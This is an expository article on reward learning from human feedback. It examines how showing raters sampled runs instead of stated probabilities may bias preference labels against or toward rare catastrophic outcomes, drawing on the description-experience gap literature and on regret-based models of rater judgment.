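# Showing Raters Sampled Runs or Stated Probabilities: How Presentation Affects Preference Labels for Risky Behavior

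## Preference labels and two ways to show a risky behavior

Preference labeling is a way to teach a machine what people want when nobody can write it down as a formula. A rater (usually a person, sometimes another AI model) compares two examples of behavior and picks the better one, and the recorded choice is a preference label. Developers gather many labels and use them to fit a reward model, a learned function whose scores for behavior predict the raters' choices. They then train a policy, the rule the system uses to pick its actions, to earn high scores. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace it to 2011 work on learning from comparisons and report uses in robotics, games, image generation and the language models behind chatbots.

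A lot of later work builds on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari players this way. The system ran three processes at once. The policy acted in its environment and produced rollouts, meaning sampled runs. The software cut segments of one to two seconds from those runs and sent them in pairs to contractors, who marked one clip as better, marked the two as equal, or declined to compare them. A third process kept adjusting the reward model to fit all the labels so far, and the policy went on training against the latest scores. A contractor needed three to five seconds per pair, and whole experiments took between half an hour and five hours of human time. The labels covered less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward model supplied the score for the rest.

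Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. Most work uses the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the score of A. For a clip, it is the sum of the scores of the clip's steps. The formula is easier to read as log-odds:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = r(A) − r(B)

If raters choose A over B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the fitted scores differ by ln 3, about 1.1. Fitting means finding the scores that make the actual labels most probable. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

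This calculation uses only the winner of each pair, not the reason for the choice. If something about the display pushed raters toward A, A's score includes that effect.

### Two ways to show a risk

Tail risk is the part of a behavior's risk that comes from rare, very bad outcomes, such as a delivery robot knocking someone over once in a thousand trips. A robot that is always ten minutes late does not show tail risk, because the delay happens on every trip.

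A rater can learn about tail risk by watching sampled runs or by reading a described outcome, which states what the behavior can lead to and how probable each result is. Watching sampled runs is like judging a driver from a handful of rides, most of which end safely even if the driver is reckless. A medicine leaflet gives a described outcome when it warns that 1 patient in 100 will have a serious reaction.

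The hypothesis is that the two formats shift labels in opposite directions because raters give rare harms too little weight when they watch sampled runs and too much when they read stated probabilities. Raters watching sampled runs may see no harm, since most clips contain none, or may discount the harm they do see. The idea comes from research on gambling choices, where psychologists call this contrast the description-experience gap. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes the underweighting of rare events in choices from experience as one of the most robust findings in that field. Prospect theory, the standard psychological account of choice under risk, predicts that people overweight rare events when the odds are stated.

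In common practice, raters almost always see sampled runs. In robotics and games, they compare pairs of clips. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) let users compare whole groups of videos, which gathered 86.7% more preferences in the same time, but the groups collect similar-looking behaviors and do not show how often one policy fails. For language models, raters usually compare two responses to the same prompt. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes five- and eight-point scales for recording how much better one response is, which developers often reduce to a win or loss. Each response is also a single sample from a policy, and a rater who reads its advice does not see what happens to the person who follows it.

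Lambert calls the design of the interface shown to raters more of an art than a science and says its effects are "not well-studied". As of 2026, he adds, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so outsiders can rarely check what raters saw.

The few existing measurements suggest that the display matters a good deal. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested showing raters a number beside each path in a simple delivery game. Some raters saw the reward collected along the path, others saw how far the path fell short of optimal play, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told the raters to use the number, but their labels shifted toward the preferences it implied. Reward models fitted to those labels led to near-optimal policies more often than models fitted to the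 control group's labels. The number was computed from the true reward, which real labeling projects do not have, so the study shows that a display can influence labels but does not yet provide one those projects could use.

Smaller nudges also affect labels. In a driving study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), raters who had first watched the car crash chose the safer clip somewhat more often than raters who had first watched it drive well. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels are products of how the question is asked. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. None of these studies varied how raters learned about the odds of a rare harm.

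### A driving example

Suppose a car can follow either of two policies. The cautious policy always has a value of 0. The fast policy saves time, worth +1, in 99% of runs and crashes in the other 1%. Which policy is better depends on how bad a crash is, so the example has two versions.

| Cost of a crash | Average value of the fast policy | Better policy on average | Misjudgment that reverses the choice |
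|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.99 − 0.50 = +0.49 | Fast | Treating the 1% as more than about 2% |
| 200 | 0.99 − 2.00 = −1.01 | Cautious | Treating the 1% as less than about 0.5% |

The policies break even when a crash costs 99. The last column follows from the same arithmetic. With a cost of 50, the fast policy is worthwhile only if the chance of a crash is below 1 in 51, and with a cost of 200, only if it is below 1 in 201. So in both versions, a rater who misjudges the odds by about a factor of two can give the wrong label.

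A rater who watches one run of each policy and picks the better result will choose the fast policy in 99 pairs out of 100, whether the penalty for a crash is 50 or 200. The fast policy is the right choice only when the penalty is 50, but the labels are the same in both cases, and collecting more of them this way will not change the majority. A rater who reads the odds and gives the 1% chance of a crash too much weight will correctly reject the fast policy when the penalty is 200, but may also reject it when the penalty is 50.

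"Right" here means better on average, which is a choice about goals. Someone who would rather give up 0.49 than accept any chance of a crash is not making a mistake. But a single label looks the same whether the rater has a considered dislike of crashes or overestimates how likely they are.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) construct the opposite case, with a rare windfall instead of a rare crash. One action pays D with probability 1/D and slightly less than 1 otherwise; the alternative always pays 1. If D is 100 and the usual payment is 0.99, the gamble averages about 1.98, nearly twice the sure payment, but loses 99% of single-run comparisons. They propose having the rater compare batches of runs and say which is better on average. With large enough batches, the better action wins most comparisons. This is a mathematical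 result that assumes the rater averages each batch without error, which people may not do.

### Scoring outcomes or scoring actions

The damage from a skewed label depends on what the reward model scores. An outcome-based reward model scores what happened in a run, including any crash. In the version of the example where crashes are worse, it would give +1 to an early arrival and −200 to a crash. It doesn't have to estimate how common crashes are. If the training environment produces crashes at their true rate, they happen 1% of the time, and the policy's average reward reflects that rate.

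A reward on actions scores the action or plan before anyone knows its result. Driving fast on this road gets a single score, which must already account for the 1% risk. If raters misjudged the odds, the score will be wrong and later training cannot correct it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a lottery. Winning is better than losing, but buying a ticket is still a poor decision. A reward model could learn either judgment from a rater who watched somebody buy a ticket and win.

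Dandekar and colleagues point out that standard RLHF assumes raters respond only to what happened in the clip. However, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports that choices depended on where a clip started and ended as well as on the reward collected in between, so people were also judging how good those positions were. When a rater prefers a fast run that ended well, the rater may therefore have approved of the result or of the driving, and the stored data do not distinguish the two.

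Preference labels for language models usually reflect the action more than its outcome, because raters judge advice before anyone has acted on it. *RLHS* (2025) proposes that evaluators give feedback only after seeing a simulation of what happened when the user followed the chatbot's advice. This brings the label closer to a reward on outcomes, but it also brings back the sampling problem, because a single simulation will normally leave out a harm that affects one user in a hundred.

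### The state of direct evidence

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have shown one group of raters sampled runs and another group the stated probabilities of the same behaviors, then compared the resulting reward models. The case for the hypothesis rests on indirect evidence from gambling studies, studies of how people read clips, and a few projects on closely related questions.

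In the closest work in reward learning, *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that standard queries often show a single fixed trajectory, while a robot moving among pedestrians faces a spread of possible results. They simulated a robot with seven available actions and ran each action 50 times per scene to estimate that spread. Synthetic raters then compared actions by their whole distribution of outcomes, under the Bradley-Terry model. Some raters averaged the outcomes correctly, while others gave extra weight to rare events and to losses, as prospect theory predicts.

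When the rater distorted the odds, a learner that assumed correct averaging chose worse actions, by the rater's own standard, than a learner that modeled the distortion. The simpler learner did better when the rater averaged correctly. But the raters were formulas, and Tung and colleagues built the distortion into them. They leave tests with people to future work, and none of their raters judged from a single run.

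The closest comparison using human participants is in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020). Thirty participants imagined driving a rental car toward a yellow light. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, while stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. Participants chose whether to accelerate or stop, first with no odds given, then after reading that the light had turned red for 19 of the previous 380 cars, and then with the chance of a red light stated as 5%. Most chose to stop each time, although accelerating was better on average at 5%.

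This is only weak evidence that format makes little difference, because everyone answered all three versions in the same order and earlier answers could have carried over. The "19 of 380" version also only described the frequency to participants, who did not watch 380 cars.

A second experiment in the same work used video. Fifty people chose between a stable tower of cups worth 20 points and an unstable one worth 105 points that fell 80% of the time, for an average of 21 points. They learned the odds from five clips of each tower, and most chose the stable one. Falls were common, and the clips showed them at their true rate, in four of the unstable tower's five clips. By contrast, a label collector who samples five runs of the fast car will usually show no crash. In both experiments, people were also choosing for themselves, and neither experiment trained a reward model on their answers.

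*From Actions to Words* (2025) also offers some evidence on text versus video when no probabilities are involved. In that study, 75.5% of participants thought a written summary of an agent's policy conveyed its overall behavior better than a video summary did, and several said the text gave them context the video lacked. However, they were rating how well they understood the agent, and a display can feel clearer while leading people to give too much weight to a 1% chance of a crash.

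## Rare catastrophes in sampled runs: how often they appear and how much they count

Raters cannot react to a crash that never reaches their screen. If each run crashes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n runs contain no crash is

(1 − p)^n

The fast car in the driving example crashes in 1% of runs, so the chance that a rater sees no crash is 99% with one run, 82% with 20, 37% with 100 and 5% with 300. Raters have to watch proportionally more runs to see rarer harms. The delivery robot has an accident on one trip in a thousand, and a rater would have to watch about 3,000 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

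Raters are even less likely to see a crash when they watch short clips like those that Christiano and colleagues used. Suppose 1 drive in 100 ends in a crash, each drive lasts a minute, and the software cuts it into 30 two-second clips. If each crash is visible in only one clip, 1 clip in 3,000 shows a crash.

### Why most samples look too safe

The raters' errors cancel out only on average. If the true crash rate is 1% and many raters each watch 20 runs, the rates they observe average out to 1%. But 82% of those raters see no crashes, and the other 18% see at least one, which is a rate of 5% or more.

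Hertwig, Barron and colleagues work through a milder case in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble that contains a 10% event, 285 will see the event exactly twice, the expected number. 323 will see it more often, and 392 will see it once or never.

The cause is the lopsided shape of the binomial distribution, which describes how many times an event turns up in n tries. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), give the standard formula for its skewness:

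(1 − 2p) / √(np(1 − p))

Positive skewness means that a few samples lie far above the average while many lie a little below it. Skewness is positive for any event with a probability under one half, and it grows as the event gets rarer or the sample gets smaller. For a crash with a 1% probability, it is about 2.2 with 20 runs and 0.6 with 300.

Each rater casts one vote per pair, so the few who see far too much danger can't make up for the many who see none. The table below shows this effect for the two versions of the driving example, assuming ideal raters who correctly average the runs they watched and compare the result with the cautious car's value of 0.

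| Runs of the fast car each rater watches | Chance of seeing no crash | Raters who choose the fast car if a crash costs 50 (fast is better) | Raters who choose the fast car if a crash costs 200 (cautious is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 20 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 100 | 37% | 74% | 37% |
| 300 | 5% | 92% | 20% |

With 20 runs, the labels are still the same in both versions. A single crash outweighs 19 early arrivals whether the penalty is 50 or 200, so each rater's choice depends only on whether they see a crash. With 100 runs, the size of the penalty matters, because raters who see one crash with a penalty of 50 still prefer the fast car. When the penalty is 200, the majority turns against the fast car only if each rater watches at least 69 runs. The proposal by Zhang and colleagues to compare batches of runs would need batches of about that size here.

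These raters make no errors of judgment at all. Any human tendency to discount rare harms would come on top.

### What people do with small samples

Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion three problems each, from a set of six. Each problem was a choice between two gambles. Half the students read the outcomes and their probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons, and each click drew one outcome from that button's gamble, free of charge. These students could click as often as they liked before choosing one gamble to play for real money.

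The students who sampled stopped early, after a median of 15 draws per problem, or about seven from each button. Of these students, 78% saw the rare event less often than its probability implied.

The problem closest to a catastrophe offered a choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled. In the sampling group, all 12 students who saw the 32-point loss less often than expected took the gamble, as did 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

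The missing-event formula fits this result well. Seven draws will miss a 10% loss 48% of the time, and 12 out of 25 is also 48%. The six students who saw the big loss and gambled anyway are harder to explain, though they are too few to support a theory. Someone who saw the loss once in seven draws had seen the gamble lose 4.6 points on average, which is worse than a sure loss of 3.

The gamble was also only slightly worse than the safe choice, losing 3.2 points on average against 3. The experiment therefore shows which way people lean when two options are nearly equal in value, but it doesn't show that they would accept a gamble as bad as the fast car when the penalty for a crash is 200. The true size of the loss may not have mattered much to the 12 who rarely or never saw it, though, because people who never see a loss can't know whether it is 32 points or 3,200.

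The gap between the two groups averaged 36 percentage points over the six problems. Later studies found smaller gaps. Wulff and colleagues pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people, from experiments in which people sampled before choosing and matching experiments with stated odds. They measured the gap in two ways. First, people who had sampled made choices consistent with giving the rare event little weight 9.7 points more often than people given stated odds. Second, prospect theory, with its settings taken from earlier research on described gambles, predicted choices correctly 13.4 points less often for people who had sampled.

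Those averages combine two kinds of choice with very different gaps. When people chose between a risky option and a safe one, the gap was about 20 points, and it widened as the rare event became rarer. When both options were risky, the gap was about 7.5 points, and by the first measure it nearly disappeared. One likely reason is that both options can contain a rare event, and neglecting one offsets neglecting the other. In 40% of these choices, people would pick the same option whether they gave rare events too much weight or too little, so the comparison could not have revealed a gap.

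The larger figure applies to the driving example because the cautious car never crashes. It does not apply to many real pairs, because either policy can fail. A small gap does not guarantee good labels, since it shows only that the two formats roughly agree, and both could still be far from the truth. If one policy crashes in 1% of runs and another in 3%, and the sampled runs show no crashes, the rater cannot tell from them which policy is safer.

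Missing events also make choices look easier than they are. Wulff and colleagues found that the typical difference in average value between two options was about 40% of the larger value when calculated from the outcomes people had sampled, but about 19% when calculated from the stated odds. When a possible outcome was missing from the sample, the typical participant chose the option with the better sampled average 89% of the time, compared with 66% when the sample was complete. So raters who have seen no crash will probably choose without hesitation and agree with one another, and no one will be able to tell from their labels that an outcome was missing.

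### Whether people also discount the harms they see

Researchers agree that small samples often contain no rare events, but they disagree about whether people still give a rare event too little weight when they see it at its true rate. The answer determines whether showing raters more runs would be enough for their labels to properly reflect rare catastrophes.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that the 2004 results were almost entirely due to sampling. One of the original problems offered a choice between a 2.5% chance of winning 32 points and a 25% chance of winning 3. If 100 people try each option eight times, about 73 of them will see the first pay nothing every time and the second pay out at least once. Those people have no evidence that the 32-point prize exists, so they aren't underweighting it when they choose the second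 option.

Fox and Hadar then reanalyzed the original data, applying prospect theory to the frequencies each student had actually seen. The theory fitted most choices, at about the same rate as it fitted choices made from stated odds. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities afterwards. The estimates correlated almost perfectly with the frequencies the students had seen (median 0.97). Prospect theory matched 40% of choices when applied to the true probabilities and 63% when applied to the students' own estimates. Guessing between two options would be right half the time, so much remains unexplained.

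Rakow, Demes and Newell (2008), in *Biased samples not mode of presentation*, reached the same conclusion with a different method. They gave people the information that others had obtained by sampling, and found that when the information was identical, the way it was presented made no difference to choices. Wulff and colleagues point out a weakness in this kind of design. If the first person never drew the rare prize, the second person may read a description in which one option always pays nothing and the other always pays 3. Both people will choose the 3, so the two formats will seem to have the same effect simply because the choice is obvious.

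Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, removed sampling error. They first found a pair of gambles that each of 121 students considered about equally good. Some of the students then chose between the gambles after reading the odds. Others looked through two virtual boxes of 100 balls, one ball at a time, until both boxes were empty. They knew they had seen every ball, and most of them kept a written tally. Of this group, 38% chose the riskier gamble, compared with 56% of those who read the odds. The rare event was a prize, so people who underweighted it would choose the riskier gamble less often.

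Barron and Ursino's second experiment is more relevant to rare harms. Twenty-four students chose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20. After every choice they saw what both options would have paid, and everyone saw the large loss exactly 15 times. They took the gamble 74% of the time, even though they overestimated its risk. When asked during the last 50 rounds how likely the large loss was on the next round, they gave an average answer of 27%.

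The 27% may be partly an artifact. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* notes that estimates of a rare event on a scale from 0 to 100% have more room to err upward than downward, so careless answers pull the average up toward 50%. But careless choices would also pull the rate of gambling toward 50%, and it was 74%. The group was small, the stakes were a few cents per round, and the two options had the same average value. Still, the result is a reason not to check raters' understanding with a quiz, because someone can give a high estimate of the crash rate and still label as if crashes hardly happen.

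Wulff and colleagues gathered the studies that had tried to reduce or remove sampling error, for example by making people draw 100 times or by controlling the draws so that they matched the true odds. The gap in these studies still averaged 14.8 points, with individual results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. That average is higher than the 9.7 points for all studies, probably because most of the controlled experiments offered a sure option. The fairer comparison is therefore with the 20-point gap for choices between a risky and a safe option. They also searched their own data for cases in which people happened to see nearly the right frequencies. They found enough to examine six problems separately, and a gap remained in five.

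Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues (2016) found the reverse in *The reversed description-experience gap*, which analyzed two existing data sets and three new experiments. Once the samples were corrected for bias, people who had sampled outcomes overweighted small probabilities more than people who had read the odds. The researchers attributed this to errors in estimating probabilities. An estimate of a 2% chance has more room to be too high than too low, so noisy estimates tend toward the middle of the scale. The researchers also identified a separate complication in problems with a sure option, because a person who has drawn 3 seven times in a row can't be certain of the payment the way a person who reads "3 for sure" can.

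The type of problem explains part of the conflict. Wulff and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the outcomes people had sampled. In choices between two risky options, people gave rare events too much weight, as they do when they read stated odds. In choices between a risky option and a safe one, the best fit was close to weighting each event by its observed frequency. Wulff and colleagues warn that these estimates are rough. Of the 32 published analyses in their review, 12 concluded that people who learn from experience underweight rare events, and 14 concluded that they overweight them.

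The labeling hypothesis should therefore allow that a gap between formats can persist even when the samples are accurate and the people who watch the outcomes weigh them correctly, because readers of stated odds may be giving the rare event too much weight. There is strong evidence that watching leads people to miss rare harms, but much weaker evidence that they also give too little weight to harms they have seen at the true rate. The best of that weaker evidence comes from people who made the same choice dozens or hundreds of times.

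### Why a harm might lose weight after people have seen it

One explanation is that people draw a second, smaller sample from memory. Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, sets out the idea with the same formula as before. If people recall k past outcomes when they choose, most of these mental samples will leave out an event of probability p whenever

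(1 − p)^k > 0.5

If a rater recalls 13 or fewer runs when making a choice, those runs will more likely than not contain no examples of a 5% event. For a 1% crash, the same is true of up to 68 runs. On this account, a rater could watch 300 runs, see three crashes and still make most choices as if there had been none, because only a handful of runs come to mind each time. Haines, Kvam and Turner (2023), in *Explaining the description-experience gap in risky decision-making*, also look for the cause of the gap in learning and memory.

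Severe harms might be easier to remember. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, tested this with 250 students, each of whom made 288 choices and saw the result of both options every time. One group chose between a sure loss of 4 points and a 10% chance of losing 40, the worst outcome in the game. In the second half of the experiment, they took the gamble 79% of the time. Another group chose between a sure gain of 36 points and a gamble with a 90% chance of gaining 40 and a 10% chance of gaining nothing. Gaining nothing was not the worst outcome in the game, and this group gambled 91% of the time. People gave the rare loss some extra weight when it was the worst possible outcome, but most still chose as if it would not happen.

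Mason and colleagues roughly reproduced these choices with a simple model in which people recall three outcomes and pick the option with the better average. If a loss has a 10% chance of occurring, three recalled outcomes will leave it out 73% of the time. The model matched the choices better when it made extreme outcomes slightly more likely to be recalled.

Recency is another possible explanation, since people who rely mostly on what they saw last may neglect a rare event because they usually haven't seen it recently. Hertwig and colleagues found that the second half of each student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%. But when Wulff and colleagues compared many experiments, they found this pattern only where people decided for themselves when to stop, not where the experimenter set the number of draws. They suspect that people stop soon after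 a result that decides their choice, which makes the last draws look influential. Rakow and colleagues likewise found no recency effect in people who only watched the draws.

Recency is probably a minor factor in labeling, because raters watch the runs but don't decide when the runs stop. However, Erev describes experiments with long series of choices in which a rare, extreme outcome had the least influence about three rounds after it happened and the most influence 11 to 16 rounds after. If raters behave the same way, a crash might affect labels a dozen pairs later more than the labels right after it. Nobody seems to have looked for this in labeling data.

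The description itself may also cause part of the gap. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* reviews evidence that simply mentioning a rare outcome gives it more weight. A person reading the odds sees the possible loss of 32 from the start, while a person clicking an unlabeled button has no reason to think about it until it happens.

### From gambling buttons to preference labels

Most of these experiments let people draw as many outcomes as they wanted, but raters see only what the interface shows them, often one run of each policy. One run will miss a harm that has a 10% chance of occurring 90% of the time, compared with 48% for the seven draws that the students typically made. Raters also can't ask for more evidence when a situation worries them, whereas people in an experiment cited by Wulff and colleagues drew 33 times instead of 11 when the stakes were ten times higher. *Mind the (DH) Gap!*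 (2026) studied people and language models using a fixed record of past outcomes, which is closer to labeling, although such a record still holds many outcomes per option.

Raters build up experience over a job, but most may still never see a rare harm. Suppose 50 raters each watch 300 runs of a policy that causes harm once in a thousand runs. Between them they should see about 15 harmful runs, so the project's data would contain the harm, but around 37 of the 50 raters would see none.

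It is also unclear what raters would learn from such experience. In the gambling studies, each button always leads to the same gamble, so people can learn how it tends to turn out. Clips usually carry no sign of which policy produced them, and the policy changes as it trains. A rater who has watched hundreds of clips may have a fair sense of how often this kind of driving goes wrong, but cannot tell whether a crash in an earlier clip came from the same policy as the safe run now on the screen.

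Long experience could even weaken a warning. Erev reports an experiment in which people knew the odds from the start. They chose 25 times between a sure loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, and from the sixth round they saw the result of each choice. They chose the gamble 49% of the time before the feedback began and 65% of the time after five rounds of it. Raters who read at the start of a job that the car crashes in 1% of runs might similarly stop acting on that warning after a series of safe clips. However, the participants were playing for their own money, while a rater loses nothing when the car crashes.

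That difference in stakes is one of several. *The Future of Decisions From Experience* (Olschewski, Luckman and colleagues, 2023) lists ways in which everyday experience differs from clicking buttons for points. People often learn from what happens to others, and they bring knowledge from elsewhere. Results may come late, and many are not numbers. All of this applies to a rater who watches a video of a car. Before seeing any clips, raters already know that fast cars can crash, whereas a student facing a blank button knows nothing about its outcomes.

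Olschewski and colleagues also note that when a possible outcome arouses strong feelings, as a medicine's harmful side effects do, people seem to pay less attention to its probability and more to how bad it is. A crash on video might therefore affect the raters who see it more than a loss of 40 points would. Laboratory results also do not always hold outside the laboratory. Investors seem to like stocks that offer a small chance of a very high return, while people who sample gambles in experiments tend to avoid such options.

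The largest difference between these studies and the failures developers worry about is how rare the events are. Developers worry about failures that happen once in a thousand runs or once in a million. Hertwig and colleagues counted anything with a probability of 20% or less as rare, a limit they called somewhat arbitrary, and the rarest event in their six problems had a probability of 2.5%. The losses that Mason and colleagues and Barron and Ursino studied came up in 10% and 15% of rounds. A car that crashed that often would not get past track testing, and raters would spot the problem within a few dozen runs.

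These experiments can't settle the open question of how people weigh harms that rare after seeing them. But the missing-event formula gives the chance of never seeing one without extrapolating from the experiments. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 runs, a rater who watches 300 runs has a 97% chance of seeing none. Unless the developers deliberately select failures to show, nearly all the labels for that policy will come from people who have never seen it cause that harm.

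## What raters infer from a risky run that ended well

Raters who never see a policy cause harm may still notice that it is dangerous. Someone who watches a car take a bend a hand's width from a cliff sees the drop and the speed, even if the car stays on the road. A rater could learn more about the risk from one run like that than a participant in a gambling study could from 20 clicks on an unlabeled button.

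The visible danger will affect the label only if the rater judges the decision to drive so close to the edge, and not just the safe arrival. The stored label doesn't record which the rater judged, so anyone who fits a reward model to it has to make an assumption.

### Three accounts of what a label expresses

The usual assumption is that raters add up the good and bad things that happen in a clip. Researchers call this total the partial return:

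partial return = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)

Here r(t) is the reward at step t of a clip with T steps. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters judge this way, and most later work made the same assumption.

The alternatives also assign values to the situations an agent gets into. Let V(s) be the average reward still to come from situation s if the agent makes the best possible decisions from then on. Let Q(s, a) be the same average if the agent first takes action a and makes the best possible decisions after that. Q(s, a) is never higher than V(s), and the difference is the average reward the agent loses by choosing a.

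Regret adds up those costs over the clip:

regret = sum over all steps of [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposed that raters tend to prefer the clip with less regret. A clip in which every decision was the best available has a regret of 0, even if it turned out badly.

Change in expected return counts what happened in the clip and adds the improvement or decline in the agent's prospects:

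change in expected return = partial return + V(end of clip) − V(start of clip)

Any of these totals can replace the scores in the Bradley-Terry model. The log-odds of preferring clip A are then A's total minus B's, or B's minus A's if the total measures regret.

The driving example shows how much they can differ. Each clip in the table covers a whole run, and all the runs start from the same place.

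| Cost of a crash | What the clip shows | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (cautious is better) | Fast car arrives early | +1 | 1.01 | +1 |
| 200 | Fast car crashes | −200 | 1.01 | −200 |
| 200 | Cautious car arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 (fast is better) | Fast car arrives early | +1 | 0 | +0.51 |
| 50 | Fast car crashes | −50 | 0 | −50.49 |
| 50 | Cautious car arrives | 0 | 0.49 | −0.49 |

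Partial return and change in expected return lead to the same labels because the clips share a starting point and no further reward or penalty is possible after they end. By either measure, an early arrival scores exactly 1 more than the cautious run in both versions. Regret does not depend on whether the fast car crashed. A rater who judges by regret would prefer the cautious car about 73% of the time when the crash penalty is 200, even after watching the fast car arrive safely. When the penalty is 50, the same rater would prefer the fast car about 62% of the time, even after watching it crash.

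Raters can judge by regret only if they know the chance of a crash or can estimate it from what they see, because the value of driving fast, −1.01 or +0.49, includes that 1% chance. A handful of safe runs doesn't give them enough information to estimate it, so judging by regret doesn't solve the problem of harms that are missing from the sample.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* also proves that labels based on results can be insufficient to identify the better action. A safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one wins a prize half the time and loses 10 the other half. Raters who follow partial return without error rank the win first, the safe action second and the loss last, whether the prize is 9, which makes the risky action worse than the safe one, or 11, which makes it better. Nobody can therefore tell from their labels which action is better, however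 many are collected. Raters who follow regret treat the win and the loss as equally good decisions, and rank both above the safe action only if the prize is more than 10. The proof depends on error-free labels. If raters make fewer mistakes when the gap is wide, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, their error rate gives some indication of the size of the prize.

When actions have no random results, regret is the change in expected return with its sign reversed, so the two measures can favor different paths only when luck is involved. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate this with tunnels in their delivery game. The vehicle's reward is −1 for each move and +50 for reaching its goal. A tunnel carries it to another tunnel chosen at random, and one exit has a sheep on it, which gives a reward of −50 and ends the run. In their example, change in expected return favors the path that ends in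 the better place, while regret favors the path that reflects better decisions.

The same thing can happen on a simpler map without the sheep. Entering a tunnel is a good bet for a vehicle far from the goal and a bad one for a vehicle close to it. If a vehicle close to the goal enters anyway and comes out even closer, its expected return has gone up, but its regret is positive because the tunnel was more likely to take it farther away.

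### Clips that stop before the harm

Short clips add another difficulty because they can end after the dangerous decision but before its consequence. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* describes two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall and the clip ends just before impact. In the other, the car starts out in danger of crashing but escapes with a scrape.

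Suppose a scrape has a reward of −5 and a crash has a reward of −200. The clip of the car heading for the wall has a partial return of 0, because nothing bad has happened yet. The clip of the escape has a partial return of −5, so it ranks lower on that measure. Change in expected return and regret reverse the order. The first car went from safety to a certain crash, so its expected return changed by −200. The second car started in a position where a scrape was the best possible result, and it got that result, so its change in expected return and its regret are both 0.

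A cut can also separate a crash from the mistake that caused it. Suppose a third clip starts when it is too late to brake and shows the car hitting the wall. Its partial return is −200, but its regret is 0 because the driver could no longer do anything to change the outcome. Its change in expected return is also 0 because the crash was already certain when the clip began. A rater who followed either measure would mark down the clip of the car speeding toward the wall, but not the clip of the impact. Most people would probably mark down the clip of the impact, so a learner designed on the assumption that they judge by regret would misinterpret their labels.

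Showing whole runs avoids these cuts. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used whole runs when they simulated raters who add up rewards, because that rule matches human judgments poorly on short clips. However, the learner must then work out which part of a long run earned the label, and one of their tasks, controlling insulin for a simulated patient, lasts 5,760 steps. Whole runs also don't correct for luck, since a complete recording of a reckless drive that ended well still has a partial return of +1.

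### Which account fits human raters

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* compared the accounts using 1,812 labels from 50 people. The participants learned the rules of the delivery game, with rewards expressed in dollars, and practiced driving the vehicle before comparing short paths. Regret predicted their labels better than partial return did, with an average prediction loss of 0.57 against 0.62 (lower is better, and guessing would score 0.69). These losses mean that the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the label a person chose, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for a coin flip.

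That advantage is modest, and it supports only part of the idea that raters judge decisions. Nothing in that game happened by chance, so regret and change in expected return made identical predictions. Because people care where the vehicle is when a clip ends, they should be better at judging clips that stop before it hits a visible wall, but the experiment cannot show whether they would recognize that a good result was due to luck.

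The regret account also assumes that people can tell good decisions from bad ones. The researchers expect this to be less true when raters have less expertise. They suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and the interface. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have since shifted labels by rewording the question.

### What raters believe about the driver

The danger of a cliff road also depends on how skilled the driver is. Dandekar and colleagues describe a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer road away from it. A rater watches a clip in which the car follows the cliff road perfectly. The short road is the better choice if the trained car will drive just as well, but if it will only roughly copy the clip, a label favoring that clip could lead it to drive off the cliff.

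They therefore propose that raters judge actions by what they expect this particular agent to do next, not by what a perfect agent would do. In their model, V and Q become averages for an imagined policy b, the one the rater believes the agent will follow:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = sum over A of [Q_b(s, a) − V_b(s)] − sum over B of [Q_b(s, a) − V_b(s)]

Two raters who watch the same clip and want the same things can then disagree because one trusts the driver more.

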